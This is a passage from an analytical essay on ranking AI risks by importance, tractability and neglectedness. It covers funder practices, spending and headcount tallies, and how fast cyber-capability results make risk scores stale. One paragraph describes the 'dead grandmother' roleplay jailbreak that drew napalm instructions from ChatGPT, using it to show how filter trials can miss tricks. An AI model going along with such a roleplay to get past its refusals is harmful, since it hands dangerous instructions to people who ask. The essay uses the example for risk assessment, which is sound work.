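Some critics argue that the formula is circular, because anyone who knows all three factors already knows what an extra million dollars would achieve, which is what the framework is supposed to help people estimate. These critics would rather directly estimate the share of the problem that each extra dollar would solve. Neglectedness then becomes one of several influences on that share, along with political opposition and the amount of coordination required.

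The objection is algebraically correct. If someone can say that $1m would solve 0.25% of Hazard C, they can multiply that by the hazard's importance, $0.9bn, to get $2.25m of harm averted. They don't need to know that the world spends $20m on the hazard.

Few people can say what the next $1m would achieve in a research field. It is easier to picture the field with twice its present staff and laboratories. Scoring importance, tractability and neglectedness separately also makes the estimates easier for others to check, since budgets are often on public record and a colleague can dispute the tractability score without reopening the rest. Separate scores are therefore useful when the assessor knows the size of the field and has only a rough idea of how it would grow. They add nothing for someone who has good data on the results of a specific project.

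### Minimum scale and increasing returns

Logarithmic returns can't hold all the way down to zero spending, because the formula would give the first dollar infinite value. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that at least $1m a year already goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

Some problems also have a minimum useful scale. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt considers a task with one part of unknown difficulty and another that predictably takes 1,000 units of work. No one can finish it with less than 1,000 units, so going from 10 units to 20 achieves nothing. Similarly, raising spending on a new vaccine from $1m to $2m could never have developed it and delivered it to billions of people, while raising spending from $100bn to $200bn might have.

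Small causes also need groundwork. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius says he had counted it as an advantage that apparently nobody was working on the welfare of baitfish or of rodents fed to pet snakes. He came to see this as a drawback as well, because the first person to take up such a cause has no earlier work to build on.

80,000 Hours replies that increasing returns probably occur only at very small scales, if at all, and more often within a single organisation than across a whole problem. It adds that early work has value as information, since it may show that a problem is easier than expected. Early work can also attract later funding. These are good reasons to start from logarithmic returns, but assessors who know the structure of a problem should use that knowledge.

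Suppose a defence against Hazard C works only if spending reaches $100m a year. The next dollar then does nothing, so the estimated return of $2.25 is wrong. The funder should treat the missing $80m as one purchase, which would have to solve 20% of the problem to return $2.25 per dollar. A funder with $5m would do better elsewhere unless it can persuade others to provide the rest.

### How far tractability can vary

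Tractability is the hardest factor to estimate, but it arguably varies much less than importance or neglectedness. If doubling the resources spent on a problem solves 10% of it, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about a thousand times the resources, to make the same progress. A thousandfold increase would surely solve more than 10% of most solvable problems. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved completely by one doubling, and such opportunities are rare. Most problems worth considering therefore lie between 1% and 100% solved per doubling, a hundredfold range.

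Cotton-Barratt's formula supports this, because the resources needed affect the result only through their logarithm. Suppose an assessor expects an even chance of success once total spending has grown tenfold, but it actually has to grow a thousandfold. The estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, but tractability falls only from 0.22 to 0.07.

So if one hazard is 300 times as important as another and equally neglected, someone who prefers the smaller one for its tractability is making a strong claim. They must believe that the smaller one is unusually easy to address, or that the larger one is impossible to address or has no plan of attack. Cotton-Barratt allows for such cases, since a near-zero chance of eventual success brings tractability close to zero. Critics of work on loss of control sometimes say that no plan of attack exists, and the hundredfold range doesn't refute that objection.

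Limiting tractability to a fixed range can also inflate a score. If an analyst redefines Hazard C to include many other harms that no current work could prevent, its importance might grow a thousandfold to $900bn a year. Spending stays at $20m because nobody works on the added harms. Under the rule that tractability can't fall by more than a factor of 100, it drops only to 0.0005. The return then rises from $2.25 to $22.50 per dollar, although the money would fund the same project. People can do this by accident when they compare a narrow problem with a broad one, such as "preparing society for advanced AI". They can avoid it by counting only the harm that the proposed work could affect.

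### Keeping the boundary in one place

All three factors have to describe the same problem. Suppose an assessor counts only the $100m of Hazard A's $2bn in spending that goes to projects with "AI" in their name. If importance and tractability stay the same, A's calculated return rises from $0.18 to $3.60 per dollar, and A moves from last place to first.

The assessor can avoid this mistake by also adjusting the tractability. Doubling the $100m adds only 5% to the total effort, so increasing it by 1% solves 0.005% of the problem instead of 0.1%, and the return is again $0.18. 80,000 Hours relies on this correction when it counts only the spending of groups that deliberately work on a problem, since doubling that spending achieves less when others make most of the progress.

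Narrow problems also tend to score better than broad ones. 80,000 Hours notes that combating malaria will look more pressing than improving global health as a whole, because malaria is an especially promising area within global health. That higher score is legitimate, but a table that compares a hand-picked part of one field with the whole of another will mislead. Someone who wants a particular hazard to rank highly can define it narrowly for that purpose.

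### Neglected solutions and good projects

A solution can be neglected even when the problem it addresses is well funded. Suppose nearly all of the $2bn spent on Hazard A pays for staff training, while a scheme for replacing old software receives $4m a year. If the scheme could remove up to a tenth of the harm, its importance is $360m a year. With a tractability of 0.05, an extra dollar averts $4.50 of harm, twice the return on Hazard C. A funder who rejected Hazard A because of its total score would miss the scheme.

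The formula can handle this if the assessor scores the solution as a problem of its own, as in that calculation. There are many more solutions than problems, though, so nobody can score them all in advance. A neglected idea in a crowded field also deserves some suspicion, because earlier funders may have tried it and given up. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that neglect of a problem is a good sign only when others have bad reasons for neglecting it.

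Michael Dickens raised a related complaint in 2016. According to Effective Altruism Concepts, he thought the framework was imprecise and objected that people were using it to choose interventions, when it was a tool for choosing focus areas. Funders pay for specific projects, such as a laboratory or a piece of software, and a weak project against Hazard C can do less good than a strong one against Hazard A.

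*Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* describes the usual reply, which is to rank causes first and then look for interventions within the best ones. This is a fair way to decide where to search, since nobody can examine every project. But it misses outstanding projects in low-ranked causes, so a funder who uses it should set aside some money for proposals outside the chosen areas.

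### When a direct estimate is better

A direct cost-effectiveness estimate measures what a particular project achieves for its cost. 80,000 Hours recommends these estimates when data on past interventions exist and the options share a common outcome, as in health economics, where analysts compare treatments by the cost of a year of healthy life. It recommends scoring the three factors instead for political advocacy, for original research, and for fields where no one knows of an intervention that works.

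Some AI safeguards fall into the first group. Anterola and colleagues estimate that safety filters cut the added cyber harm from a publicly available model from $67.9bn a year to $39.3bn. If the filters cost companies $2bn a year (an invented figure), each dollar averts $14.30 of harm on average. This calculation doesn't require knowing what the world spends on cyber defence. It doesn't show what the next dollar spent on filters would do, though, and the filters' effect is itself an assumption. But a company can test filters against real attempts at misuse and correct the figure, which it can't do with a tractability score.

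Most research on loss of control belongs in the other group, because nobody can look up what similar past projects prevented. For this group, the three factors give a rough first ranking. 80,000 Hours uses its own scores this way, weighing them against other evidence, and it doubts that any problem is 10,000 times as pressing as another, even when their totals differ by eight points.

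## Measuring neglectedness and tractability for AI risks

An assessor scores an AI risk's neglectedness by how much money and work it already receives, and its tractability by how much of the risk a larger effort would remove. There are no official statistics on either, so funders rely on rough tallies and their own judgement.

### How four organisations choose

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, has used the three factors to decide which areas to enter since its earliest days, its staff wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Cari Tuna, one of its two main donors, told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that neglectedness alone doesn't justify a grant, because people may avoid a problem that is hard to solve. For riskier grants, her staff look for a credible path to success and people with the right expertise. This approach treats the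 factors as a checklist and doesn't require scoring them.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes the organisation's traditional method as equalising marginal returns, which means moving money between areas until an extra dollar does the same good in each. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, now wants to give more attention to ambitious goals. Many of Coefficient Giving's best grants would not have shown up in a marginal comparison, because staff had to recruit a founder or build an organisation before there was anything to fund. ITN scoring has the same weakness, since it estimates the return on adding slightly to existing effort. Berger still values the older method because it lets a funder back good projects without imposing its own strategy on the people who run them.

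80,000 Hours has moved furthest from numerical scores. Its website director, Arden, explains in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* that earlier versions of its problem list had numerical weightings. Staff dropped them because the calculations didn't determine their views and the numbers seemed more precise than they were. The ranking now combines surveys of staff and outside advisers with the previous list, and one person makes the final call. The three factors still shape the result. 80,000 Hours calls the ranking a best guess and is "pretty sure" it is wrong in places. Dropping the scores was honest, but it made the ranking harder to check because readers can no longer see which factor put a problem where it is.

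Neglectedness can still change a problem's ranking considerably. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) added AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to seize and keep control, near the top of the list. The organisation was unsure how likely or severe they would be, but so few people worked on them that it thought they might deserve extra workers even more than the risk of AI systems themselves taking over. It also warned that the case for working on them could weaken as more people did so.

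The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the investor Jaan Tallinn, does use numerical estimates, but for projects rather than causes. Its evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant, and software uses those estimates to simulate how to divide the money. The results can differ greatly from a plan made at the level of causes. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide from the grant-making platform Manifund, SFF expected to give $2–4m through the "Freedom" track of its 2026 round. Its recommendations for that track came to $31.2m, about half the total.

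Longview Philanthropy mostly designs giving strategies for wealthy donors and finds its grants through its own research. Manifund describes no scoring system at Longview. None of the four appears to rank AI risks with a numerical ITN score today.

### Counting the money

Manifund lists 13 funders of AI safety. Its figures are often best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
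|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| SFF | $35m | $64m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Nine others | $62m | $338m |
| Total | $566m | $1.85bn |

The totals include some money twice, for instance when one funder gives through another. The largest entry also depends heavily on what counts as AI safety. Coefficient Giving's figure for 2025 could be any of these:

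- $157m for technical AI safety research
- $324m for every grant in its public database under its AI fund
- $351m for technical safety, security and building up the field, by its own later account
- $409m for the AI fund plus a second fund for global catastrophic risks

The last figure is 2.6 times the first. Manifund's $1bn figure for 2026 is broader still, because it is the sum Coefficient Giving allocated to catastrophic risks in general. In March, Berger wrote that Coefficient Giving's AI funding might not increase dramatically this year. Part of the apparent tripling in the table therefore comes from a change in what is counted. But the narrower figures are too low, because the public database leaves out large grants, including one of $160m.

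Growth at the other funders looks more solid. Together they expect to go from about $160m to about $850m, although $250m of that comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by November.

The table excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and what governments spend on their institutes. These sources overlap. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27m, has taken money from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several charitable funders. An assessor could record it as government, company or philanthropic spending, or mistakenly count it under all three.

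### Counting the people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 do technical research, and 500 work on policy, governance and advocacy. For each organisation, the author made what he calls an intuitive guess at its headcount, based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

The list includes about 110 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and about 135 at government bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Removing or adding these groups gives the following counts:

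| Who counts | People |
|---|---|
| Universities, non-profits and start-ups | about 855 |
| The same, plus government institutes | about 990 |
| The same, plus company safety teams | 1,100 |
| Everyone reducing any AI risk, by 80,000 Hours' upper limit | 10,000 |

Including companies and governments raises the first count by only 29%, which hardly affects neglectedness. The increase is small partly because the analysis counts only company teams that work full-time on safety research. Its author accepts that many other employees may do some safety work. If the four companies had another 2,000 people (an invented figure) testing for misuse, training models to refuse dangerous requests and protecting model weights, the total would be 3,100.

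Some readers of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought its headcount was too low, and others thought it was too high. One noticed that its author keeps revising past numbers upwards as he discovers people who had been in the field for years, and estimated from this that the true technical count is 50 to 100% higher, which would bring the total to between 1,400 and 1,700. But a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which the analysis lists with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to advanced AI. If that were true of the whole policy list, the total would fall to 725.

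Estimates of neglectedness also depend on whether the assessor counts dollars or people. Funding roughly tripled in a year according to Manifund's figures, so by that measure AI safety became about a third as neglected. The number of technical researchers has grown by about 21% a year. When money grows faster than the supply of people who know how to use it, an extra dollar does less good than an extra researcher.

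### Biosecurity, cyber defence and persuasion

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that pandemic prevention receives $1bn a year from philanthropy, and that total spending on reducing the chance of worst-case pandemics is probably under $10bn. Neither figure separates out AI, which is appropriate for most purposes. A stockpile of masks or a system that detects new viruses in waste water works equally well against a pathogen designed with a chatbot, so counting only projects with AI in their title would miss most of the effort that reduces the hazard.

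Cyber defence is much better funded. Gartner, a market research firm, puts worldwide spending on information security at a little over $200bn in 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists five organisations and 21 people under "AI security". Most of Gartner's total should still count as spending on defence against AI-enabled attacks, because software updates, backups and network monitoring stop intruders whether or not they use AI.

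No comparable total exists for work on AI persuasion. The field analysis has no category for it, and counts some of the people who measured AI's persuasive power under the UK institute, where they work. Among the largest funders in Manifund's guide, the closest programme is the one on reason and democracy at Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit. A broad count would add social media companies' moderators, election authorities and teachers of media literacy. Nobody knows what share of their work would reduce the effect of a persuasive chatbot, so choosing a broad count over a narrow one could change the result a hundredfold or more.

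### One risk under two counts

For catastrophic pandemics, the estimate of neglectedness depends heavily on which spending is counted. An extra $1m adds 0.1% to the $1bn of philanthropic money, but only 0.01% to a total of $10bn. Counting only philanthropic money therefore makes the risk look ten times as neglected, a difference of two points on the logarithmic scale that 80,000 Hours used for its scores. The true difference is probably somewhat smaller, because $10bn is an upper limit.

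As with Hazard A, a lower tractability score should cancel the higher neglectedness of the narrow count, but only if all the dollars are equally useful. Suppose a dollar from outside philanthropy does a third as much to prevent a worst-case pandemic as a philanthropic dollar, because much of that money pays for general preparedness. The effective total is then $1bn + $9bn ÷ 3 = $4bn, which makes the risk a quarter as neglected as under the narrow count and two and a half times as neglected as under the broad count.

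Comparing philanthropic spending on one risk with total spending on another can greatly overstate how neglected the first is. AI safety received about $0.57bn from philanthropy in 2025, so on philanthropic money alone it is about 1.8 times as neglected as pandemic prevention. Comparing that $0.57bn with the $10bn total for pandemics would make it seem nearly 18 times as neglected. 80,000 Hours' guide puts spending on climate change at more than ten times spending on pandemics, while its current list puts it at 500 times.

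The gap is even wider for cyber offence. If an assessor counts only the $100m (another invented figure) spent on projects aimed specifically at AI-enabled attacks, the hazard looks 2,000 times as neglected as it does if they count the whole security industry's spending. That adds 6.6 points, more than most differences between AI risks in importance or tractability.

### Effort that has not arrived yet

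Current spending may be a poor measure of the total effort a problem will receive. *Neglectedness should account for AI labour* argues that neglectedness should cover all the work others would eventually do, including work by future AI systems. Its example is infinite ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with infinite amounts of good and harm. Hardly anyone works on it now, but AI systems may solve its problems later, so a philosopher who starts today may add little.

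Counting future AI labour can greatly lower a hazard's neglectedness score. Suppose 1,100 people work on a hazard for three years, which makes 3,300 person-years, and AI systems add the equivalent of 30,000 person-years in the third year. An extra person-year is then about a tenth as large a share of the total as it would have been without the AI systems. But if the problem must be solved by the end of the second year, the AI labour comes too late to reduce that share.

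The same essay names four features that make a problem bad to leave for later. It may have a deadline, as pre-release model tests do. It may need solving before AI reaches a certain level, because people can't safely use AI labour until it is solved. Future AI systems may be bad at the task, or people may not trust them with it. And companies may not assign AI to it, perhaps because the problem is unglamorous, taboo or against a developer's interests.

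These features separate the four hazards better than current budgets do. Companies have strong financial reasons to use AI for cyber defence, so that hazard will probably become less neglected without help from charities. Loss of control has the second and third features, since people would have to trust AI systems before letting them work on making AI trustworthy. Biology is mixed, because AI may design better vaccines and detectors, but people will still need years to stockpile masks and install air-cleaning lights in buildings. Persuasion may have the fourth feature, because a developer gains little by making its own product less convincing.

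*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models how much new wealth could reach AI safety over the next decade. It starts from an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that donors may have $370bn in assets to give and could spend $37–100bn a year on all causes. If 5% of the $37bn went to AI safety, it would match the field's total expected funding for 2026. But that money is far from certain. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in many new donors.

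Counting future AI labour when measuring neglectedness is right in principle, and it gives funders a reason to pay now for work that can't wait. In practice, it replaces a rough count of the people now working on a risk with a forecast of how capable AI will be and who will direct it, and that forecast can largely determine the score. An assessor should therefore calculate neglectedness once with current effort and once with expected future effort, and report how much of the difference comes from AI labour.

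### What can stand in for tractability

No one has measured the tractability of any AI risk. Funders often judge it by asking what is holding a field back. Berger writes that in early 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team concluded that better models had made experimental research more tractable, and that the field now lacked money and people more than promising ideas. The team raised its giving from $46m in 2024 to $157m in 2025. A shortage of money in a field with good ideas is a reasonable sign that more money will help, but it doesn't show how much of the risk the money will remove.

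A filter that blocks 95% of dangerous requests in a trial may solve less of the problem than that figure suggests, because the trial covers only the tricks its designers thought of. 80,000 Hours' guide describes how people could get instructions for napalm from ChatGPT by asking it to play a dead grandmother who used to work in a napalm factory. A trial that used only direct questions would have missed this. The result is also a poor measure of what further spending would achieve, since a company that already blocks 95% of requests may find that another million dollars blocks almost no more.

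Experts can also estimate a risk with and without better safeguards. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12% when they assumed mitigation, a drop of about 43%. By Cotton-Barratt's formula, tractability is 0.43 ÷ ln 2, or 0.62, if the safeguards would double current spending, and 0.43 ÷ ln 100, or 0.09, if they would multiply it by 100. The experts didn't estimate the cost of the safeguards, so their answers are consistent with either figure.

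One past grant offers good evidence that a small amount of money can help build a field. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student-run summer programme that trained five people in its first cohort. The programme, now called MATS, takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security.

MATS is weaker evidence about risk, because nobody knows how much each researcher it produces reduces the chance of a catastrophe. It admits 4 to 7% of applicants, and people who get through such a selection might well have found work in the field anyway. The first grant also went to a field with very few people in it, so its results are a poor guide to what the same sum would do for a programme with dozens of staff.

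Berger's letter also presents MATS as one of the organisation's successes. A funder's record would be more informative if it set a goal for each grant in advance and published every result, including those of grants that achieved nothing. Over a few hundred grants, the success rates at different levels of funding would start to show how quickly returns diminish, which is a much better indication of tractability than a list of the best grants.

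## Keeping scores valid while capabilities change

A hazard score that is correct in January can be wrong by June, because new AI models come out every few months and each can change how many attacks people attempt, how often those attacks succeed and how much damage they do.

### How a correct score goes wrong

Suppose a hazard causes one unit of harm a year today, and that this rate doubles every five months. If *D* is the doubling time in years and *n* is the number of doublings in the period, the total harm is:

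total = (*D* / ln 2) × (2ⁿ − 1)

Two years contain 4.8 doublings, so the total is (0.417 / 0.693) × (27.9 − 1), or about 16 units. An assessor who holds the first score constant expects 2 units, about an eighth of that. The error is hard to notice early because the hazard causes about 0.8 units in the first six months instead of the expected 0.5, and more than half of the 16 units come in the last five months.

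If growth stops after six months, the rate stays at 2.3 units a year and the two-year total is 4.2 units. The constant score is then wrong by a factor of about two.

A risk matrix has the same problem. Each likelihood band on the British register is about five times as high as the one below, so a likelihood that doubles every five months moves up one band a year. The register assesses malicious risks over two years, which is long enough for such a risk to move up two of the five bands.

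### Whether harm follows capability

The five-month figure comes from tests of AI models, and the example's weakest assumption is that harm grows as fast as the test results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the cyber tasks models can complete by how long a human expert would need to do them. A model that can do tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily cause twice the damage. If harm grew only with the square root of task length, it would double every ten months, and the two-year total would be about 5 units instead of 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says the evidence doesn't show how these capabilities will carry over to attacks on defended, real-world systems.

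Harm can lag behind capability because criminals have to get into a network and avoid its security staff, which most tests leave out. They may also have to wait for access to a model without safeguards. Peter Haigh of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre says that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the closed models to fix weaknesses first.

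A constant lag between closed and open models lowers the level of harm but does not slow its growth. The lag also makes the near future easier to predict, because today's closed models show roughly what criminals will be able to download in six months.

Harm can also exceed what test results suggest. AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, and says this understates what models can do with more tokens. A skilled person working with the model might do even better. And if AI progress stopped, criminals would keep learning to use existing models, so harm could keep growing.

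### Forecasts that results overtook

Most experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

The same experts thought such a result would make a large human-caused epidemic five times as likely, so by their own reasoning, their baseline estimate was out of date before the institute published it in July 2025.

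*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that forecasters also badly underestimated progress in 2021 on MATH and MMLU, tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and underestimated it again in a follow-up contest for 2023. Experts in AI were further off than the other forecasters. These examples all concern test scores. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, forecasters expected far more novices to succeed than did. So an assessor who raises a likelihood every time a model beats a test may well raise it too far.

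In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Two models released in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. In the two-year example, the revision after three months of new evidence nearly triples the harm, from 6.7 units to 18.9.

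Leaving out any single model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other groups have found similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks from the results of METR, a research non-profit. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research estimates a doubling time for cyber of 5.7 months since 2024, against 9.8 months since 2019. The choice of starting date therefore matters about as much as the choice of tests.

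### Tests that ran out

AISI could not say whether the April models had started a faster trend, partly because its tests had become too easy. Its longest task takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without the token limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length for them.

Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles behind Murray and colleagues' estimates, ran out in a similar way within a year.

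AISI then spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

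The result has large caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error let the models start from a better position than AISI intended. Haigh warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the jump from no successes to no failures is hard to fit with any smooth growth curve. If a hazard depends on this skill, its likelihood could stay near zero for years and then rise sharply with one model release.

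### How often people update their scores

The table compares the age of some documents with the growth in cyber capability over the same time, assuming a doubling every five months.

| Document | Dates | Gap | Growth over the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Risk Register | 2025 edition, then July 2026 | Up to 18 months | Up to 12-fold |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | April 2025, still in use September 2026 | 17 months | 11-fold |
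| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | September 2025, then April 2026 | 7 months | 2.6-fold |
| The 272-expert study | Last round November 2025, published June 2026 | 7 months | 2.6-fold |

The last column applies only to cyber offence, and most of the register's entries, such as floods, have nothing to do with AI. The comparison is also a little unfair to the companies, because they can test new models without rewriting their frameworks. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR count in which nine of twelve company policies specify how often models must be evaluated. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, contains a new assessment of biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities.

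OpenAI had been tracking those same three categories since April 2025. Testing each new model keeps the scores current for hazards already on the list, but other hazards aren't scored until a new framework adds them. After the Hugging Face breach, that looks like the more serious delay.

In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years" (Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026)). In December the NCSC told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The newest of those analyses were then eleven months old, long enough for capability to grow four- to fivefold.

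### Where urgency belongs

If two hazards would do equal harm, but one could happen in 2027 and the other is unlikely before 2040, the nearer one seems to deserve money first. An assessor might therefore want to add urgency as a fourth factor, alongside importance, tractability and neglectedness.

Importance, tractability and neglectedness already cover most of what people mean by urgency, provided the assessor ties each one to specific dates. Importance covers the harm within a stated period, so the 2027 hazard scores far higher over the next two years. Tractability falls when an opportunity passes. For example, a developer can no longer keep safeguards on a model after publishing its weights. Neglectedness depends on whether other people will start working on the problem in time to help. Adding a separate urgency score would count these facts twice.

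The three factors don't show whether to spend a dollar this year or next, but the assessor can calculate the return for both years. An extra dollar spent on Hazard C this year averts $2.25 of harm. If the hazard's expected harm doubles every five months, next year's harm will be 5.3 times this year's. If spending on the hazard also triples and its tractability stays the same, an extra dollar next year will avert 2.25 × 5.3 / 3, or about $4.

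Money that buys a single year of protection, such as a monitoring contract, does more good if spent next year, but money that buys lasting protection, such as a replacement for an old computer system, does much more good if spent now. It averts $2.25 of harm this year and 5.3 times as much next year, about $14 in total, assuming the protection doesn't wear out as attackers improve.

Starting early also matters more for work that takes a long time, since a defence that takes a year to build has to be started a year before it is needed. Waiting makes more sense when an early version would soon be obsolete. Filters written for the weaknesses of today's models may be useless against next year's, and a cyber test built over five months may only work once. A funder can reasonably pay now for people, stockpiles and basic security, and put off work that depends on the details of current models.

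### Dating scores and making them conditional

The cheapest repair is to print a date and an expiry date beside each score. The expiry date depends on how large an error the assessor can accept:

time to expiry = doubling time × log₂(acceptable error)

With a doubling time of five months, a score that is allowed to be wrong by a factor of two stays valid for five months, and one that is allowed to be wrong by a factor of ten stays valid for 17 months. A ranking can stay valid longer than the scores behind it. Hazard A's expected harm is four times Hazard C's, so if only C's is growing, A stays ahead of C for ten months, and Hazard B stays ahead of C for 17 months.

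If an expert panel needs a month to rescore each scenario, it can't redo a long list every five months, so it should start with the hazards whose rank is closest to changing. Expired scores should stay in the table, marked as expired, because an empty cell would look like a small risk.

An assessor can avoid some rescoring by making scores conditional on a level of capability. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it asked survey respondents to estimate the chance of an epidemic with and without AI that matches virologists on a test. When o3 passed the test, readers could move from the 0.3% estimate to the 1.5% estimate without a new survey.

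Choosing the condition is difficult. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to imagine that a model had passed the test in early 2026, which most of them thought unlikely. They may have answered 1.5% because they pictured a world where AI was advancing quickly in every way. The trial with mid-2025 models found no clear benefit for novices in the laboratory, so 1.5% may be too high for the models that actually passed. The institute also used conditions closer to the harm, such as AI enabling half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. Meeting such a condition is better evidence of danger, but checking it takes a laboratory trial lasting weeks, while a written test takes a few days.

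Conditional scores are also least certain at the high capability levels that assessors will need next. Murray and colleagues found that their experts' estimates differed more as the hacking puzzles got harder. Models now solve nearly all the puzzles, so assessors have to use the estimates on which the experts agreed least.

### Triggers for rescoring

A trigger is an event that makes an assessor rescore a hazard before the current score expires. The most obvious trigger is the release of a new model, and OpenAI's system cards already work this way. But this trigger can come late. In a letter to the prime minister on 30 November 2026, AISI warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and that the public may never see some of them (Inc. Russia). Governments may therefore learn what the models can do only after a long delay.

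A model can also improve without a new name. AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview that completed a simulated attack no model had finished before, and concluded that notable jumps don't always require a new release. These events would make better triggers:

- A model under development passes the highest capability level for which the assessor has a conditional score.
- Someone publishes the weights of a model as capable as one that was previously restricted.
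- The best models solve nearly all of a test that a score depends on.
- A serious incident happens in a way the scenario did not include.

Using the first trigger requires companies to report on unreleased models. Triggers also need ongoing monitoring and cause false alarms. If every new version sets off a full review, reviewers will soon be too busy to review any of them well, so a short check should come first.

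### Scoring a range of growth rates

Nobody knows how fast harm will grow, so the assessor can calculate the score for several growth rates. Suppose Hazard C's expected harm starts at $0.9bn a year and grows because events become more frequent or more costly, while the expected annual harm from Hazards A and B stays constant. Over two years, A's expected harm is $7.2bn and B's is $19.2bn.

| Growth in Hazard C | C's expected harm over two years | C's rank |
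|---|---|---|
| None | $1.8bn | 3 |
| Doubles every 5 months, stops after 6 months | $3.8bn | 3 |
| Doubles every 8 months | $6.1bn | 3 |
| Doubles every 5 months | $14.5bn | 2 |
| Doubles every 4 months | $27.3bn | 1 |

C would stay in last place under AISI's first estimate of the doubling time, but would move up to second place under AISI's second estimate. If C's growth slows down, the ranking stays the same.

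A slowdown should have a row even though AISI said in December that there was no evidence of one in cyber capabilities (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)). In its letter, AISI says that shortages of computing power and new training data, and models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results, could slow AI progress. It also warns that AI could speed up its own development in 2027, which is a reason to include a rate faster than the current trend.

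The average of these outcomes depends mostly on the fastest ones. If C has an even chance of not growing or of doubling every four months, its expected harm is about $14.5bn, the same as if it were certain to double every five months. A committee therefore can't ignore fast growth just because a slowdown is equally likely. The drawback of using a range is that anyone who wants C to rank first can argue for a four-month doubling time. The assessor should therefore fix the growth rates and their probabilities before calculating how they affect the ranking.

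## Scoring fat-tailed hazards and adaptive attackers

When nobody knows how fast a hazard will grow, its expected harm depends mostly on the fastest growth anyone allows for. Similarly, some hazards are fat-tailed, meaning that a few very rare and very large events account for much or most of their expected harm.

### How a fat tail works

The usual model of a fat tail is the power law, or Pareto distribution. If *m* is the smallest loss that counts as an event, then:

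chance that an event costs more than *x* = (*m* / *x*)ᵃ

The tail exponent *a* sets how quickly large losses become rare, so a smaller exponent means a fatter tail. The mean loss is *m* × *a* / (*a* − 1) if *a* is above 1 and infinite otherwise.

With an exponent of 1.1, a loss ten times as large is 12.6 times as rare, so each tenfold range of losses adds about 79% as much to the mean as the range below it, and the mean is finite. With an exponent of 0.6, a loss ten times as large is only about four times as rare, so each range adds about two and a half times as much as the one below it, and the mean is infinite.

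Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1 and a minimum of $1m. Half of all events cost less than $1.9m, but the mean loss is $11m. Only about 1 event in 2,000 costs more than $1bn, and these events account for half of the expected harm. About 1 in 4 million costs more than $1tn, and these account for a quarter of the expected harm.

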